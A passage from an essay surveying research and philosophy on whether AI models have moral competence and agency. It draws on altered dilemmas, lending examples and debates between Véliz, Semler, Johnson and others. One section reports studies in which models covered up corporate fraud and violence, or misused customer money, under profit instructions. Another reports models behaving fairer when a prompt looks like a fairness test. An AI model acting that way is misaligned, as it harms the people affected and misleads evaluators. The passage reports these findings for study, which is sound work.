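The opposite failure is to give the same answer after the facts have changed. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested for this in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (2024; final version 2025) by altering well-known cases. In a standard dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and most ethicists would override them. In the altered version, the parents had already consented. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where several of the researchers work, many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. The team also altered an old riddle in which a surgeon can't operate on a boy because he is her son. Their version said outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

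According to a passage from the paper quoted in Mind Matters (2025), the team ran each question ten times on seven models, so these were probably not stray errors. The models are now old, and developers have had plenty of time to train newer ones on these particular cases, so passing the transfusion case today would prove little. The study established that a model can give the accepted answer to a famous dilemma without using the fact that makes the answer right.

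Fairness tests have a similar weakness. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) kept each dilemma and each person's identity the same and changed only how the model learned the identity. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the prompt left out the explicit label and the model had to infer the identity. This also happened when the model inferred correctly, so misidentification doesn't fully explain the rise. The paper calls this pattern performative compliance, because the models were fairer when the question looked like a fairness test. A bank could easily miss the problem if it tested its agent on applications that state the applicant's religion and then used it on bank statements that show donations to a mosque.

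### When the instructions point the wrong way

In these tests somebody asks the model what is right. A company is more likely to give a model a commercial goal that raises a moral question indirectly. Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy tested this in a 2024 paper, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, named after Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange misused its customers' money. They prompted models to act as the head of a financial firm that could use customers' assets to pay its debts, then varied conditions such as the expected profit and the regulation. The models differed widely in how willing they were to misuse the money. They also responded to incentives roughly as economic theory would predict, so they did not treat the customers' ownership of the money as decisive.

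A 2026 study, *I must delete the evidence*, tested newer models in a harsher scenario, in which a company's agent learns of fraud and violence. Most of the 16 models, instructed to protect the company's profits, went along with the crime in at least half of the runs, although Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. The scenario was artificial, and the researchers had explored different prompts before settling on it, so the proportions don't predict how often a real bank's agent would do this. But ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the result, because most of the models went along with the crime even though almost any of them could explain, if asked, why covering up a violent crime is wrong.

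### Acceptable answers and the right reasons

Two doctors each accept a patient's refusal of treatment. One has checked that the patient understands what will happen, while the other wants to go home. Nobody could fault either doctor from the patient's notes. The difference appears when the next patient is confused and in pain, because the first doctor asks more questions and the second leaves without doing so.

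Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues apply this distinction to language models in a 2026 *Nature* paper. A model shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence when it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Most tests measure performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. The philosopher Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. That preference is evidence of performance, and perhaps partly of style. One of the researchers behind such a comparison told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery.

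The main obstacle to measuring competence is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a tester can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, which include most of the standard dilemmas and much commentary on them. The roadmap therefore calls for cases that a model can't have seen and in which the familiar answer is wrong. One of its examples, according to UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

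Morality also depends on many considerations, and a competent judge must respond only to the relevant ones. In May's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Under the roadmap, testers would therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant facts within the same case, along with the wording and format.

A good test case is the man who refuses his heart tablet because a neighbour told him it destroys the kidneys. The doctor should try again to persuade him. A tester could alter the case in several ways.

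| Change to the case | Advice from a model that responds to the right reasons |
|---|---|
| He refuses on a Tuesday, or the prompt lists the options in reverse | Still try again |
| The neighbour's claim appears once, in the middle of ten pages of notes | Still try again |
| He understands the tablet fully and simply wants no more medicines | Accept his refusal |
| He has already agreed to take it, but the text otherwise reads like a refusal | Point out that there is no refusal |

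The tester needs to use both relevant and irrelevant changes. Let r be the share of relevant changes after which the model gives the right new answer, and s the share of irrelevant changes after which it keeps its old one. A model that always says "try again" scores 0 on r and 1 on s. One that picks at random between two answers scores about 0.5 on each. Doctors use the formula r + s − 1 to judge diagnostic tests. It gives 0 for the first model and about 0 for the second, and only a model that tells the two kinds of change apart can get close to 1.

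*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored how well models identified morally relevant features, weighed them and combined them into a judgement. On standard written cases, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. Several models did worse than those people when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones, which is much closer to what a real loan file looks like.

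Zhu and Lazar think the pessimists have gone too far, although Lazar co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*. They re-examined a benchmark called MoReBench, in which philosophers wrote a scoring list for each of hundreds of dilemmas, stating what a good analysis should contain. Written analyses by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72% against those lists. But the models had been asked to write analyses, not scoring lists, and nobody expects a single analysis to mention every relevant point. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write scoring lists too, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the points on the philosophers' lists.

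The models' lists also included considerations that the philosophers had left out. Across 100 dilemmas, these outnumbered the considerations found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. The benchmark required criteria to be general enough to apply to different good answers, but 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke this rule. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

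This is good evidence against the claim that models miss what matters, but weaker evidence that they weigh it well. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its lists, and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet the two small models scored only about 54% for their written analyses. Since a small model beat a much stronger one at listing, the test probably measures how much moral vocabulary a model has picked up, and all of the models have picked up a lot. Another model did the scoring and may have been generous to long lists. Zhu and Lazar treat weighing considerations and reaching a recommendation as more advanced than listing them, and say their results only partly support the claim that models can do the more advanced work.

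Both sides could accept that language models can usually identify the morally relevant facts when asked. They disagree about whether those facts control the decision when nobody asks, when the case is unfamiliar or when the instructions favour something else. The evidence from the altered cases, hidden identities and corporate cover-ups suggests that the facts often don't control the decision in these situations.

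Looking inside the model would be a more direct test. Researchers can trace some causal links between a model's internal representations, but according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), they can't yet do so well enough to confirm that a verdict is based on the morally important considerations. Asking the model for its reasons is easier, although its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. For now, the best evidence is how the model behaves across many well-chosen variations.

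A bank can't check a model's answers to every case that will ever arise, so it can't rely on acceptable answers alone. This is why Haas and colleagues think that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. If a model refuses loans because the applicants can't afford them, its later decisions will probably be sensible too. If it refuses them because the applications resemble ones that banks have refused before, it will go wrong when the resemblance is misleading, as the pneumonia model did about asthma. May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but that future ones might be.

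Even a perfect test of this kind needs somebody to decide in advance which facts are relevant, and people differ about that across cultures and fields. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism and don't think a clever test can solve it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to avoid it by testing only for structure, without comparing the model to human judges, much as Wasson and colleagues do. But a model could rank values with perfect consistency and still put them in a terrible order. To test a model that helps to allocate kidneys, a hospital would have to decide whether a patient's history of alcohol abuse is irrelevant, like the day of the week, or relevant, like the chance of a successful transplant.

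## Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Some philosophers think a being has to feel something before it can grasp why harm matters. They would deny that a lending system understood what it was doing to the people it refused, even if it responded to every relevant fact and ignored every irrelevant one. Others think a machine could grasp why harm matters without feeling anything.

An invented case helps compare the two views. A man looks after his disabled mother and works as a bookkeeper when he can. He earns $3,000 a month for eight months of the year and $1,500 a month for the other four, when her condition is at its worst. He applies for a loan to install a shower that she can use. His living costs are $1,900 a month and the repayments would be $300, so he would need $26,400 a year, and he earns $30,000. His $3,000 in savings would cover the shortfall in the four lean months even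 if they came first. The bank's system refuses him anyway because his income is irregular.

### Véliz's argument from moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that only sentient beings can be moral agents. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends much as people do, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Its ability to do good and harm is not enough to make it a moral agent, since the weather can do both. Véliz asks whether we can coherently think of it as one.

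She regards algorithms as partial moral zombies because they resemble people only in certain tasks, such as choosing job candidates. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it about rocks either, and she sees too little evidence of feeling in either.

Her argument has roughly five steps:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, a being must know from experience what pain is like.
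2. A being that feels nothing lacks this knowledge, and nothing matters to it, so it can't value anything.
3. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons, because a moral reason has to matter to whoever acts on it.
4. Autonomy, in the sense that is relevant to morality, requires a being to govern itself by its own values and to respond to reasons. Accountability requires it to recognise other people's moral claims and answer for how it treats them.
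5. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are neither autonomous nor accountable.

The first step doesn't require a moral agent to have suffered every kind of harm. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have some sense of what pain is. When we think about doing something that would injure someone, we imagine the injury and may flinch, which helps to stop us.

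The second step in the argument is that a weight on a list isn't yet a value. Véliz writes that for an AI that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. This fairly describes a lending program in which someone at the bank has entered how much weight to give a borrower's dollar. If that person changed the weight from 1 to 0.1, nothing in the program would provide a reason against the change.

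Véliz illustrates the third step with a robot that sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. For Véliz, the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no wish to relieve her arms and no idea how aching arms feel. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without some sentiment.

She finds most of the eight meanings of autonomy that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes irrelevant to moral agency. One of them, getting by without other people's help, applies even to a tornado. The two she considers relevant are self-governance and responsiveness to reasons. Her example of a system with neither is the advertising software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality US colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. A human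 recruiter could decide that this preys on vulnerable people and resign, but the software can't assess its own objective.

Véliz adds that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This fits language models less well than the advertising software, since a user can change a model's recommendation by telling it in plain English that the carer has savings. She could reply that the savings still don't matter to the model, but then her case depends entirely on the second step. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, because identifying ethical problems and responding to them adequately requires sentience.

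The argument combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about caring. Each needs its own support, because a being can know how pain feels without caring about other people's pain. A torturer, for example, uses his knowledge of how pain feels in his work, but that knowledge doesn't make him care about his victim. This doesn't refute Véliz, who claims only that feeling is necessary for moral agency.

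### Semler's robot

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a team of engineers and philosophers could in principle build a robot that is a moral agent, even if consciousness were the only thing they couldn't give it. She means phenomenal consciousness, which is broader than sentience because it includes experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as seeing a square. She accepts that information in one part of the robot's mind would need to be available to its memory and reasoning, but a being without phenomenal consciousness could have that too.

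Semler defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already defended a "mind-less morality" with much looser criteria, but Semler's standard is close to Véliz's, so she and Véliz disagree about more than the meaning of "moral agent". She examines four capacities that a moral agent needs.

The first capacity is action. On the usual account, beliefs, desires and intentions cause intentional action. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, and there is nothing it feels like to hold that belief. Many philosophers define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a longing for it. The example is less convincing when applied to her further goal of sharing what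 she knows, which Véliz could say matters to her only because she can feel. Semler replies that such an abstract goal needn't involve a feeling either.

Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness, equality and pain. People can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. Pain is a harder case, but Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept, which includes how pain feels, from the third-personal concept we use to think about other people's pain. Her robot would know how pain changes people's behaviour, that they want it to stop and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

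In her account, responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. In her example, a man would injure a bystander by taking the shortest way home. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against that route, and take the longer way for that reason. People often feel the pull of such reasons, but they also make moral decisions without feeling it, or despite a contrary feeling. A bank employee might feel sorrier for a charming applicant than for a rude one and still apply the same standard to both.

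The fourth capacity is moral understanding, on which the two philosophers disagree most. Semler doesn't claim that any existing system has all four. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler argues that current language models and reinforcement learning systems don't act in the relevant sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their moral competence is minimal. She and Véliz therefore agree that the bank's system is not a moral agent, but they disagree about what it lacks. Semler also thinks that even if someone built a moral agent without consciousness, it would be the wrong kind of agent to make certain moral decisions.

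### Six abilities and one refused loan

Semler relies on the philosopher Alison Hills's 2009 account of moral understanding. According to Hills, a person who understands why something is so has six abilities, all concerning the link between a conclusion and the reasons for it. In the carer's case, the conclusion is that refusing him the loan was unfair, and the reason is that he can afford it, so the refusal harms him without protecting him or the bank.

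| Ability | In the carer's case | Evidence that a system has it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A loan officer explains why the refusal was unfair | It works out that the explanation would fail if the repayments were $900 a month |
| Explain it in one's own words | The carer's mother asks what the bank did wrong | It gives the same reason in new words, with an example that fits |
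| Draw the conclusion from the reason | The system has his accounts, and nobody mentions fairness | It identifies the refusal as unfair before the letter goes out |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | A fishing guide earns her whole income in summer and saves enough for the winter | It identifies a refusal as unfair to her too, although she cares for nobody |
| Give the right reason for the conclusion | The system learns only that refusing the carer was unfair | It picks out his yearly income and savings, not sympathy for carers |
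| Give the right reason for a similar conclusion | The system learns only that refusing the guide was unfair | It picks out her savings and doesn't mention caring |

A scoring model has none of these abilities, because it only produces a number. A language model is harder to judge, because four of the six abilities involve explanations, which a model trained on human writing can produce easily. The bank therefore has to check that the explanations match the decisions, using new cases and the kinds of variations that language models have often failed to handle. If the model's explanation is that the carer's savings make the loan affordable, its decision should change when a tester removes those savings.

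The list of six abilities doesn't include feeling, and Semler concludes that moral understanding doesn't require it. But the list may be incomplete. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that people sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and that their emotional reactions can reveal what is wrong with it. A loan officer might feel uneasy about the carer's refusal before she finds the reason. Semler replies that, even on Sliwa's account, emotion is only one way to gain this knowledge, so a being without emotions could gain it another way. Semler's reply seems right about learning that the refusal is wrong, but it's less clear that the other ways give the same grasp of what is bad about it.

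### The moral Chinese Room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses a rulebook to work out which symbols to send back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese, but the symbols mean nothing to him. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything.

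Semler mentions a moral version, in which the man responds to moral reasons without moral understanding. He might receive loan files in a language he can't read and follow a rulebook to stamp some of them "approved". He would approve the carer's loan and turn down an applicant whom the debt would ruin, without even knowing that the files were about people who needed money.

The moral room shows that a good record of decisions doesn't prove understanding. Semler agrees, since she treats responsiveness to reasons and understanding as separate capacities. But the moral room is poor evidence that understanding requires feeling, because the man in it is conscious and knows what pain and worry are like, yet understands none of his decisions. A translation of the files would help him understand them, whereas feeling pain as he worked would not. He also fails Hills's test, because he can't explain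 a decision in his own words.

Searle's supporters could add to the rulebook in his Chinese room until the man inside sent out a good explanation for every decision. A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Anyone who rejects this reply has to say what the system still lacks when it has every ability on the list. Feeling is an obvious candidate, but the thought experiment includes no argument that feeling is what's missing.

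Véliz discusses the Chinese Room to answer a possible objection. People no longer worry much about whether a digital assistant really understands them, as long as it does what they ask, so a critic might argue that they should be equally relaxed about moral agency. One of her two replies is that programs act on stand-ins for moral reasons. A designer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might program it not to make them cry, and then the robot wouldn't vaccinate a child. This is a version of the objection that morality can't be written down as rules, and it is weaker against systems that learn from examples.

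Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that people who design and use harmful algorithms will escape blame if the public treats the algorithms as moral agents. That is a good reason for a bank not to describe its software as a moral agent. But a belief can be dangerous and still be true, so the reply doesn't show that a machine without feelings must lack moral understanding.

### Psychopaths, empathy and motivation

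Some critics of Véliz think algorithms fail as moral agents only because they aren't yet intelligent enough. She answers by pointing to psychopaths, who are often as intelligent as anyone else but show no genuine remorse or sympathy. They can report what other people consider wrong without any conviction of their own. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

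If Véliz is right about psychopaths, intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so a lack of sentience can't explain why they fail as moral agents. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, since nobody could feel guilt or compassion without being able to feel at all. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This correlation fits her view, but a third factor could dull both their pain and their concern for others.

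Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality and not care about it, which would make them moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fail to be moral agents because of wider problems with governing themselves rationally. She also considers an argument by the philosopher Elisa Aaltola, who compares psychopaths with autistic people. According to the research Aaltola uses, psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share those feelings, while autistic people share them but find them harder to work out. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler thinks that an agent who could accurately work out how everyone felt would have all the information it needed, even if it shared none of their feelings.

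These comparisons can't settle much, because everyone in them is conscious. A psychopath who feels no pity still knows what pain feels like. Nobody has studied a being that reasons as well as a person but feels nothing.

In her other major reply, Semler argues that if only feelings could move people to act morally, they would always be acting for the sake of their own feelings, which most philosophers deny. But Véliz can deny it too. A woman who helps a stranger out of pity is moved by a feeling, but she may be trying to help him, not to make her own pity go away. Semler's better argument is that a robot could have a desire, in the functional sense, that other people be well off. Véliz would reply that a state which merely produces helpful behaviour isn't caring, and she makes a similar point about the "drives" that some computer scientists attribute to AI systems. The step from feeling nothing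 to valuing nothing depends on whether Véliz is right, and neither philosopher has an argument that should convince the other.

### Blame, shame and the reasons behind the rules

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma reaches much the same conclusion as Véliz by asking what a moral agent must be able to do. It must choose freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves four abilities: using moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the wrongness of harming people on purpose, recognising which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principles to clear cases. In Himma's view, people and dogs can both act, but only people can deliberate about reasons. He thinks each capacity needed for moral agency presupposes consciousness.

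These requirements are similar to Semler's, except for free choice. None of them refers to experience, so the claim needs an argument. Himma's clearest argument is that accountability requires consciousness, because it makes sense to praise or censure only a being that can have conscious states like pride and shame.

In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, Bernáth (2021) imagines blaming someone who agrees that you have good reason to be angry and promises to do better, but who feels nothing. You would wonder why you had blamed her when you could simply have told her what was wrong with her action. For Bernáth, blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel bad, so blaming a being that can't feel is pointless.

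Semler accepts that praise meant to please would be out of place with her robot, but says the robot could still deserve credit for helping someone because it was right to help. She admits that philosophers who put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility won't be convinced. So even if she is right about understanding, a machine without feelings may be incapable of one kind of responsibility.

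Bernáth's second consideration is that a care robot without consciousness could follow the rules of good care without understanding why they were good. People know from experience how much rudeness and indifference can hurt, and they can use that experience to revise the rules they inherited. Bernáth accepts that the robot might still make good decisions in complicated situations, so he disagrees with Semler about what the robot would understand, but not necessarily about what it could do.

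He also attacks an argument for extending moral responsibility to unconscious machines, which he finds in Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage, among others. Its first premise is that no relevant difference separates an advanced machine from a person. If so, people should decide whom to hold responsible by looking at the consequences, and holding machines responsible might have good ones. The last premise is that anything it is useful to hold responsible really is responsible.

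Hage defends the first premise by claiming that physical causes explain all human behaviour, so conscious experience itself has no effect on what people do. Bernáth replies that similar reasoning would show that conscious experience doesn't exist, since science has not explained how it is possible either. If we trust our experience that pain exists, we should also trust it when pain seems to make us pull a hand away from a hammer.

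The other premises are weaker. To judge whether someone was responsible for a harm, people look at what happened before it, not at how useful blame would be. No one knows what would follow if society began to blame machines, and philosophers still disagree about whether blaming people does more good than harm. These are good objections, but they don't affect Semler, who relies neither on the consequences of blame nor on the claim that consciousness has no effects.

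### Whether ethical judgement is personal

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases his objection on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not, and he compares three people who rely on advice. Adam's father is in a coma. If doctors stop treatment, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam follows the recommendation of a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, and sleeps well. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a mechanic decide how to repair his car.

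Brian and Charles behave sensibly, because anyone with the right skills could solve their problems for them. In Sparrow's view, Adam has hardly thought at all. If he later believes that the app was wrong, he will be the one who feels remorse, however good the advice seemed at the time.

Sparrow also argues that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar choice, and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that could give its words this authority, and it has no face or body that could show real remorse. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that their designers and users have to do all the ethics.

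The case of Adam is a weaker argument against machines than it looks. He would be just as shallow if he handed the decision to a panel of professors, who have feelings. His case shows that he can't pass on his responsibility, which could be true even if the app understood his situation perfectly.

The bank's decision about the carer is also less personal than Adam's. A bank wants any two loan officers to give him the same answer, and he could reasonably complain if the result depended on whether the officer had ever nursed a parent. An officer with that experience might be the first to see what his irregular income meant, but she could then explain it to the others, and the bank could change its form. Sparrow's point about authority seems stronger in medicine. A patient deciding whether to stop treatment may learn something from a person who has faced the same choice, and a machine that produced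 the same words couldn't offer that.

### Facts about pain and the feel of it

Véliz and Semler both accept that people can understand harms they have never suffered. Véliz thinks they do this by drawing on their own experiences, so anyone who has felt pain at all has some basis for understanding other harms. Semler doubts that such experience contributes much. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise someone for claiming that it is. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus.

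These examples show that a little experience isn't enough to understand every harm, but not that a being could understand morality without any. Semler admits this, and calls her claim partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how some acquaintance with bad feelings helps a being understand the rest of morality.

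Frank Jackson's thought experiment about colour suggests an answer to the first question. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether she learns anything when she first sees red. Semler points out that they assume Mary already has the concept of red, which is probably true. But if she does learn something, it is what red looks like. Similarly, a being that had never felt anything would not know what pain feels like, and that feeling may be what makes pain bad. Such a being could explain that the refusal was wrong because the carer now lies awake worrying about his mother, but if asked what was so bad about worrying, it would have to rely on what other people had reported.

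The second question is harder for Véliz. A bank that charges a customer more because of his religion wrongs him even if he never finds out and never feels any worse. Understanding that wrong requires a grasp of equality and relevance more than of pain. If feeling matters mainly for understanding suffering, its absence is a bigger obstacle in a clinic, where so much depends on fear and pain, than in a bank checking whether its refusals were fair. Véliz could reply that unfairness can't matter to a being to which nothing matters, but that is her claim about caring, which doesn't depend on knowing what pain is like.

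Human cases give only limited evidence about whether moral understanding requires feeling. People with a rare inherited condition never feel physical pain, yet they can understand why it is wrong to break someone's arm, which counts against the idea that understanding each kind of harm requires its own kind of experience. But these people feel fear, grief and embarrassment, so they have the minimum of feeling that Véliz requires. Language models are no better as evidence. A model can describe in detail how a refusal affects a carer, but it learned to do so from text written by people who had been hurt, so its fluency doesn't show that a being could understand harm without drawing on anyone's experience.

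## Whether an ethical machine is an agent or only an object

People who call a machine "only an object" may mean that it can't act for moral reasons, that nobody can wrong it, or that nobody can sue it. Each claim needs its own argument, because a machine could be an object in one sense and not in another. If the bank's system doesn't understand why it was unfair to refuse the carer, it seems natural to call it an object in the first sense and blame the bank.

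### Computers as parts of what people do

The philosopher Deborah Johnson defends one of the best-known versions of the object view. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers belong to the moral world but can never be moral agents on their own. She starts from a standard account of action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, which includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
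2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect reaches someone whom it can help or harm.

The bank's system seems to meet the last four conditions. When it refuses the carer, an internal calculation causes a letter to go out, and the letter harms him. Johnson denies that computers meet the first condition. She argues that they have no mental states, and that even if their internal states were called mental, they would have no intention to act, which she thinks comes from an agent's freedom. In her example, John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. They have the same beliefs and desires, but only John forms an intention to act.

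Some philosophers reply that computers can be free too, because some learning programs are not fully deterministic. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way. That seems right, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. It shows only that we lack a reason to treat them as free. She also admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, which makes it a difficult standard to apply to anything else.

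Johnson thinks that philosophers have wrongly treated machines as neutral, like rocks. Natural forces shape a rock, while a designer sets up a machine to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. The designer and the soldiers who laid the mine never intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson concludes that the designer, the machine and the user act together, and that we should evaluate all three.

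Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways of getting in. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this only means that they took a risk by releasing something whose effects they couldn't foresee. Her answer narrows the responsibility gap, because people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict the harm. But it doesn't close the gap. A clinic might test a ranking program carefully, have good reasons to use it and still harm a patient in a way nobody could reasonably have expected.

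### Whether machine ethics rests on a mistake

Müller goes further in a short piece for AI4Europe (2021), arguing that machine ethics rests on a confusion about what machines are. He imagines a self-driving car with the rule "if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1", meaning that the car should brake if there is a human on the road who isn't moving. The English version sounds like an obligation, but a toaster follows a rule of the same form. It turns on its heating coils if someone has pressed the button and the heat sensor is below its maximum, and nobody thinks it is trying not to burn the toast.

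Müller says people make this mistake because they infer inner states from behaviour. If a brick falls on a woman's foot and she screams, we can fairly conclude that she is in pain, because she is like us in other ways. He thinks the same inference is a fallacy when a machine screams.

The toaster example shows that following a rule isn't enough to have an obligation, but it doesn't rule out that some machine could have one. A single nerve cell also responds to its inputs fairly mechanically, yet people, who are made of such cells, have obligations. To exclude more complicated machines, Müller needs a further argument, such as Véliz's claim that moral agency requires feeling.

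Not all machine ethicists make the mistake he describes. MedEthEx calculates which action fits a principle for cases where a patient refuses treatment. Someone can find the program useful without believing it feels bound by that principle.

Müller would keep a different kind of machine ethics, based on Aristotle's idea that a good thing is one that serves its purpose well. The virtues of a good paring knife are its sharp, flexible and narrow blade. A good machine contributes to human purposes, and ultimately to the happiness of people and other animals. If it fails, its makers are responsible. On this view, an object can be ethically better or worse without having any obligations.

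### Choosing whether to build something we would owe

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks we can't simply discover the moral status of machines. She defines a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions, and a moral patient as something whose well-being a society takes responsibility for preserving. Societies already protect some objects, such as flags and holy books, so a society could decide to protect robots, but Bryson is more interested in whether it should.

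Machines differ from animals because we choose what machines are like. Nobody can redesign a dog so that it doesn't mind being kicked, but engineers can build a robot that doesn't fear injury or want higher status, and they can back up its memory so that little is lost if it breaks. Since we can avoid building machines that we would have obligations to, Bryson thinks it would be wrong to build them, because they could suffer or compete with us, with little or no benefit to them or to us.

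Bryson accepts that a machine can take a moral action in a limited sense, by recognising and choosing the option its society prefers. A trained dog can do the same, but that doesn't make either of them responsible. She wants owners and operators to answer for what a machine does, and manufacturers to answer for its malfunctions, as they do for other products. Otherwise a company could replace its staff with software and assign its legal duties to the software, and bankrupting or jailing the software would deter no one.

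A common objection, which goes back to Kant's remarks about cruelty to animals, is that people who mistreat humanlike machines may come to mistreat other people. Bryson replies that we could either treat such machines as if they were human or make it obvious that they are not. She prefers the second option, as did a group of British researchers who drew up principles for robotics. They wanted designers to avoid deceptive appearances and make it clear that a robot is a machine.

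Bryson's argument is about what people should do, so it doesn't depend on Johnson's claim that machines can never be moral agents. Its weakest point is the premise that engineers know how to leave suffering out. That premise seems safe for a lending score but less so for a large trained model, because nobody writes the model's dispositions line by line and nobody knows for certain what produces suffering. If someone ignored her advice and built a machine that could suffer, mistreating it would still be wrong even though it shouldn't have been built, just as parents who should have waited to have a child still have a duty to care for the child.

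### Agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) take almost the opposite view to Johnson's, arguing that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

Floridi and Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is considered. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features someone has chosen to look at, along with the values each can take. Suppose three people discuss an old car. A collector mentions that it has had only one owner, a mechanic that the engine isn't original, and an economist that spare parts are expensive. They can all be right, but nobody can say whether the car is in good condition without first deciding which features count.

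They choose a level with three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without a direct outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which the system changes its state.

A hypothetical insulin system in a hospital could meet all three criteria. It reads a patient's blood sugar and adjusts his insulin, so it is interactive. It switches to a cautious night setting by its internal clock, even if his blood sugar hasn't changed, so it is autonomous. After a few nights it gives him less insulin for the same reading because his blood sugar had fallen too far, so it is adaptive.

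For a nurse who sees only the readings and doses, the system is therefore an agent. An engineer who can read all the code and stored data sees a fixed formula that turns past readings into the next dose. At this level the system isn't adaptive, so it doesn't count as an agent.

Floridi and Sanders make this point with Menace, a device that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board, and each bead in it for a possible move. The operator draws a bead to choose each move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made, and if it wins, the operator adds more of them. Someone watching a series of games sees Menace learn to play, but looking inside the boxes reveals only a fixed procedure for moving beads.

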